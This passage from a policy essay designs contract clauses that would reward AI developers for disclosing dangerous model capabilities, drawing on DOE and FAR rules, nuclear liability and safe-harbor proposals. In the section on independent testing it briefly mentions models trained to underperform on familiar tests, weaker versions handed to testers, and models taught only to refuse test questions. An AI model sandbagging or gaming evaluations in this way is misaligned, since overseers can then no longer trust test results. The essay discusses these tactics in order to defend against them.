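This hypothetical clause begins with the kind of trigger discussed earlier, which covers breaches of safety requirements, specified test results, and results too uncertain to rule out a capability. The trigger raises F above zero for a capability that breaks no rule. A short first report could be due within 72 hours, as it is for defense contractors, and the full analysis within 45 days, as in DOE's guideline.

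A developer could avoid the trigger by giving the model poor tools or stopping a test just before the model reaches the threshold. It could also call a result preliminary for months. Counting the deadline from the first dated record of the result prevents that delay, but only tests run by someone else are likely to reveal poor tools or a test stopped early.

The agency also needs a way to respond to a reported capability without treating it as misconduct. Under DOE's security rules, the Secretary of Energy can order a contractor to correct a situation that puts classified information at risk even if the contractor has violated no rule, and the contractor can then be fined only if it disobeys the order. An AI agency could likewise answer a report with an order for specific safeguards. The developer would have no violation on its record, so it would have less reason to withhold a report.

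Under the FAR clause, contractors disclose violations to an Inspector General. An AI clause should likewise name an office that is not involved in the purchase and has technical staff who can understand test results. Confidential handling lowers L, the developer's collateral loss from disclosure, because customers and rivals don't learn of the problem right away.

Confidentiality can also help a developer hide a problem. The developer could mark every page as proprietary, or report an embarrassing fact and then claim that nobody may discuss it. The clause should therefore protect the report but not the underlying facts. The FAR already lets the government pass disclosures to other executive agencies with a proper interest in them. When the government warns other developers about a shared weakness, it should not name the company that reported it.

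### Protecting the fee and paying for the delay

The government should also promise in the contract not to reduce the developer's fee for an event the developer reports promptly. This lowers L by the amount of fee at risk, which may be small compared with other losses, as a $2 million profit is next to a $60 million delay. Developers might try to use the protection for ordinary poor performance, for instance by describing a late delivery as a safety pause. Limiting the protection to the contract's triggers and, as DOE does for waivers, excluding willful and repeated violations would make this harder.

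An agency can also pay a developer to look for violations. The federal rules on *Incentive Contracts* allow fee arrangements to motivate "contractor efforts that might not otherwise be emphasized". The agency could pay for each agreed test, whatever the result, which would reduce the cost of an audit (*a* in the condition for looking). The agency should choose the tests, because the developer would probably pick cheap ones that it expected to reveal nothing.

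Payment for repair and delay has the largest effect on the developer's decision to disclose, but it is also the easiest term to abuse. If a delay costs the developer $20 million, but it claims $60 million and receives half, it makes a $10 million profit by reporting. It might also claim for a delay that would have happened anyway because the product wasn't ready. The contract could fix a daily rate for delay and record the planned release date before testing begins, with evidence that the date is realistic. It should cap the payment below the developer's likely loss so that the developer doesn't profit from finding a danger.

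### Limits on using the report

A developer will hesitate to hand over the main evidence against itself. The defense rule prevents officials from treating the report alone as proof of poor security. An AI clause could go further and bar the agency from using the report to impose contract penalties, but still let it act on what it learned independently. This would reduce R, the penalty after reporting. The agency would still need the freedom to reject a model it had learned was dangerous, but it could agree not to count the report against the developer's next bid.

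Such a promise would bind only the government that made it. California, which is not a party to a developer's federal contract, could still quote a disclosure in a lawsuit, as it quoted OpenAI's publications. Victims could still sue too, and they should be able to, because an agency should not give away their claims. Protection against states and private plaintiffs would need legislation. Without it, the contract can lower L only partway.

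A company that expects to be exposed could also report everything just beforehand, hoping to prevent the evidence from being used against it. DOE's exception for reports made under pressure would work here too. False or seriously incomplete reports should lose all protection.

### Penalties for concealment

The $140 million penalty in the example would be hard to include in an ordinary contract, because US courts generally won't enforce a contract payment that is meant to punish and far exceeds the likely loss. DOE can impose its fines because Congress authorized them. A government without such a statute can withhold fees, end the contract or exclude the developer from future purchases. How well these threats work depends on how much the developer values government business.

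In the United States, the contract could also make use of the False Claims Act by requiring the developer to certify, with each invoice, that it has reported every triggering result. A company that knowingly signed a false certificate could owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, provided the certificate was material to payment. The FAR clause would then require the company to disclose that violation too. Three times the loss on a small contract might still be well below $140 million.

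Heavy penalties can also discourage late reports. Suppose the penalty is $240 million and a developer misses the deadline. If it stays silent, it has a 30% chance of losing $300 million (the penalty plus $60 million from the delay), or $90 million on average. If the contract treats a late report like concealment, reporting costs the full $300 million, so the developer will probably never report. If the charge for lateness is $20 million, a late report costs $80 million including the delay, which is less than the average cost of silence. The charge should rise with each week the report is late but stay low enough to make reporting worthwhile.

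Some managers would respond to large penalties by discussing bad results only in person and writing nothing down. The contract should require dated logs from the test systems, because it is harder to keep a result out of those logs than to leave a conversation unrecorded.

### Independent tests and employees who speak up

Independent testing raises p, the chance of discovery. If it raised p from 30 to 50 percent in the example, the minimum penalty would fall from $140 million to $60 million. Independent testing can also remove the developer's reason to avoid looking for violations, if the government pays for the tests and requires the developer to allow them.

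The developer might give the tester a weaker version of the model or train the model to do badly on familiar tests. A tester that depends on the developer for most of its income may not test thoroughly. The agency should therefore choose and pay the tester, verify that the tested version is the one in use, and keep some of the tests secret. Testers also need their own reporting duties, as the incidents in Irregular's tests showed. A tester that finds a problem should notify the developer and the government on the same day, so that neither can ask it to wait.

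Reports from employees can raise p without any new tests. The FAR clause requires larger contractors to have a hotline or similar channel for anonymous or confidential reports, but it exempts contracts for commercial products and services from this requirement. Those could well include an agency's contract for access to a model already on the market. The AI clause should therefore include its own requirement for a channel, let staff contact the government recipient directly, and cover employees of subcontractors and testing firms.

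The clause should also require the developer to protect the bonus of any manager who promptly reports an honest mistake. Some employees will exaggerate, and someone who deliberately caused a problem may report it to gain protection. Whoever receives a report can check the facts before acting, and protecting employees from retaliation need not excuse their own misconduct.

### Proposals based on nuclear liability

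Published proposals that draw on nuclear law mainly concern who pays for a catastrophe. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued that developers of the most advanced models should have limited, strict and exclusive liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Strict liability means victims need not prove fault, and exclusive liability means they cannot sue anyone else in the supply chain. Developers would have to carry insurance, and Trout expected insurers to model the risks, monitor their clients and press for stricter regulation.

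Including near misses makes the proposal useful for disclosure, because an insurer would want to know about events that almost became catastrophes. The insurer's inspections would also make discovery more likely. But a developer that expects a report to raise its premium has another reason to keep quiet, so the policy would need to offer a discount for disclosure or withdraw cover for concealment.

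Trout went further in a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposing that the government indemnify developers against risks too large for private insurers. Unlike DOE's contractors, developers would pay for this cover, and the fee would depend on their risk. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. This would draw out what developers know without waiting for an incident. It could fail if experts at competing companies agreed to give reassuring answers.

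*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes commercial nuclear insurance as evidence that insurers can price rare events, contrary to a common objection. Utilities had largely refused to build reactors without affordable cover. The Price-Anderson Act then required insurance and provided a government backstop, and insurers have since made considerable efforts to price the risk at each reactor site. But they have priced only the risk they bear, because policy limits protect them from the largest losses. An AI insurer would also lack the decades of operating records that reactors have produced.

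Others object to the nuclear comparison because nuclear weapons are under central control, face clear physical constraints and cause separate, recognizable catastrophes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) answers that civilian nuclear power is a better comparison than weapons. It concedes, though, that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear than nuclear ones. This matters for a contract because inspectors can measure a radiation release, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance. The insurance policy and the disclosure clause should use the same definition, or a developer might have to report an event to the government while denying to its insurer that it happened.

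Copying the indemnity without the fines and credit would give developers less reason to be careful, as Price-Anderson did for DOE's contractors, and would not reward disclosure. It would make more sense to offer the indemnity only to developers that accept the disclosure terms, since the indemnity could be worth far more than any fee.

### Safe harbors and early warning

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue independent researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety testing. This would help outsiders find problems and so raise p, but it would not protect a developer that reports its own problems. Companies may worry that attackers will pose as researchers, so the promise can cover only those who follow agreed rules, such as telling the company about a flaw before publishing it.

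*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the US government appoint a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies that can prepare defenses. The proposal fits the earlier case of a capability that breaks no rule, because its purpose is preparation, not punishment. However, a coordinator would do little to reduce the $60 million cost of reporting.

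Some liability proposals could make disclosure more expensive. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) favored extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe. This gives developers a stronger reason to prevent such events, but a developer's own account of how close it came to disaster could multiply what it owes. Courts or legislators could reduce the extra damages for developers that had reported promptly, which would preserve the incentive for prevention and give developers a reason to be candid.

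### Where the comparison with DOE weakens

DOE owns or leases the sites where its contractors work, and can send its staff in or stop the work. An AI developer owns its model, computers and test records. An agency that dislikes a report can stop using the model, but can't stop the developer from selling it to others. Any right to enter the developer's premises, inspect its logs or delay a release has to come from the contract or legislation, and the developer can refuse the contract if the agency asks for too much.

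An AI developer can afford to refuse such terms if most of its income comes from elsewhere, whereas a DOE site contractor may have only one customer for that work. If an agency pays a developer $20 million a year, the whole contract is worth less than the $60 million delay in the example. Losing the contract for five years would cost the developer only $100 million in revenue, and less than that in profit, while the example requires $140 million. A government could pool the purchases of all its agencies under one set of terms, so that concealing something from one agency would put every contract at risk. Small contracts might still be enough to get developers to report incidents promptly, but not to accept long delays.

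Competition further discourages disclosure. A company that reports a capability and postpones its release may permanently lose customers to a rival that stays silent. The government can reduce this disadvantage by putting the same terms in every developer's contract and testing all their models at about the same time. But the government can't remove it entirely while some competitors sell nothing to the government.

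DOE also understands its hazards better than most AI buyers would understand theirs. Its staff have worked with plutonium and contamination for decades and can often judge whether a repair has worked. An agency buying AI may be unable to tell whether a developer has removed a capability or only taught the model to refuse the questions in the test. An AI contract should therefore give promised corrections less weight than DOE does, and make part of the reward depend on a later test by someone other than the developer.

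The most awkward difference between nuclear contractors and AI developers is that a developer can profit from creating the danger it reports. A nuclear contractor gains nothing by contaminating a building and reporting it, but an AI developer may deliberately train a model to find software flaws because customers want that ability, and the same training may make the model better at attacks. If the contract then pays for the delay, the public shares the cost of a risk the developer chose to take.

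Excluding deliberately developed capabilities from the payment seems fair, but it would give developers a reason to call every dangerous result an accident. The agency could ask them to state the aims of major training runs in advance and refuse payment for results that those aims made likely. A developer that reports such a result should still keep its protection from penalties. Otherwise the exclusion would discourage developers from disclosing the capabilities they had worked hardest to produce.

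### Who receives reports in a multinational project

If several countries built or bought an advanced AI system together, they would have to decide who hears about a problem first. Sending every report to every government makes it harder for any one of them to suppress a report, but increases the risk of a leak. If each of ten governments has a 3 percent chance of leaking a report, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one will leak it is 26 percent. With two governments, it is about 6 percent. A leak could give attackers a description of a new capability, and fear of a leak gives the developer a reason not to report.

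The members could give the full report to a small joint office with staff from several countries, and send all governments a short notice at the same time. The notice would state the kind of danger and any urgent precautions without explaining how to reproduce the result. Members would need a rule for who could see the full report, since laws on classified information may prevent some staff from reading a report written in another country.

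No government should be able to keep a report to itself. A member's intelligence service might want to use a hacking capability before other members know about it, and the country where the developer is based might want to protect a national company. A fixed deadline for notifying all members would limit both risks, provided that the developer had to report to the joint office and its own government could not waive that duty. Employees would also need to be able to report directly to the joint office, with protection against retaliation in the country where they work.

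The promises to the developer would also have to bind every member country. Otherwise, one member's prosecutors could obtain the report from the joint office and use it as evidence despite a promise not to. The agreement should settle whether a report to the office satisfies duties under laws such as the EU AI Act, or the developer must file several reports with different deadlines.

Members would have to divide the cost of delays, as companies and states already do for international nuclear liability. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, the Paris Convention combines at least €700 million of private insurance with at least €500 million from national insurance and €300 million backed by several states. An AI project could similarly make the developer pay for the first part of a delay, the host country the next and all members the rest. The host country might then favor a short delay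 to limit its share, so the members should not let it decide alone when the model is safe to release.
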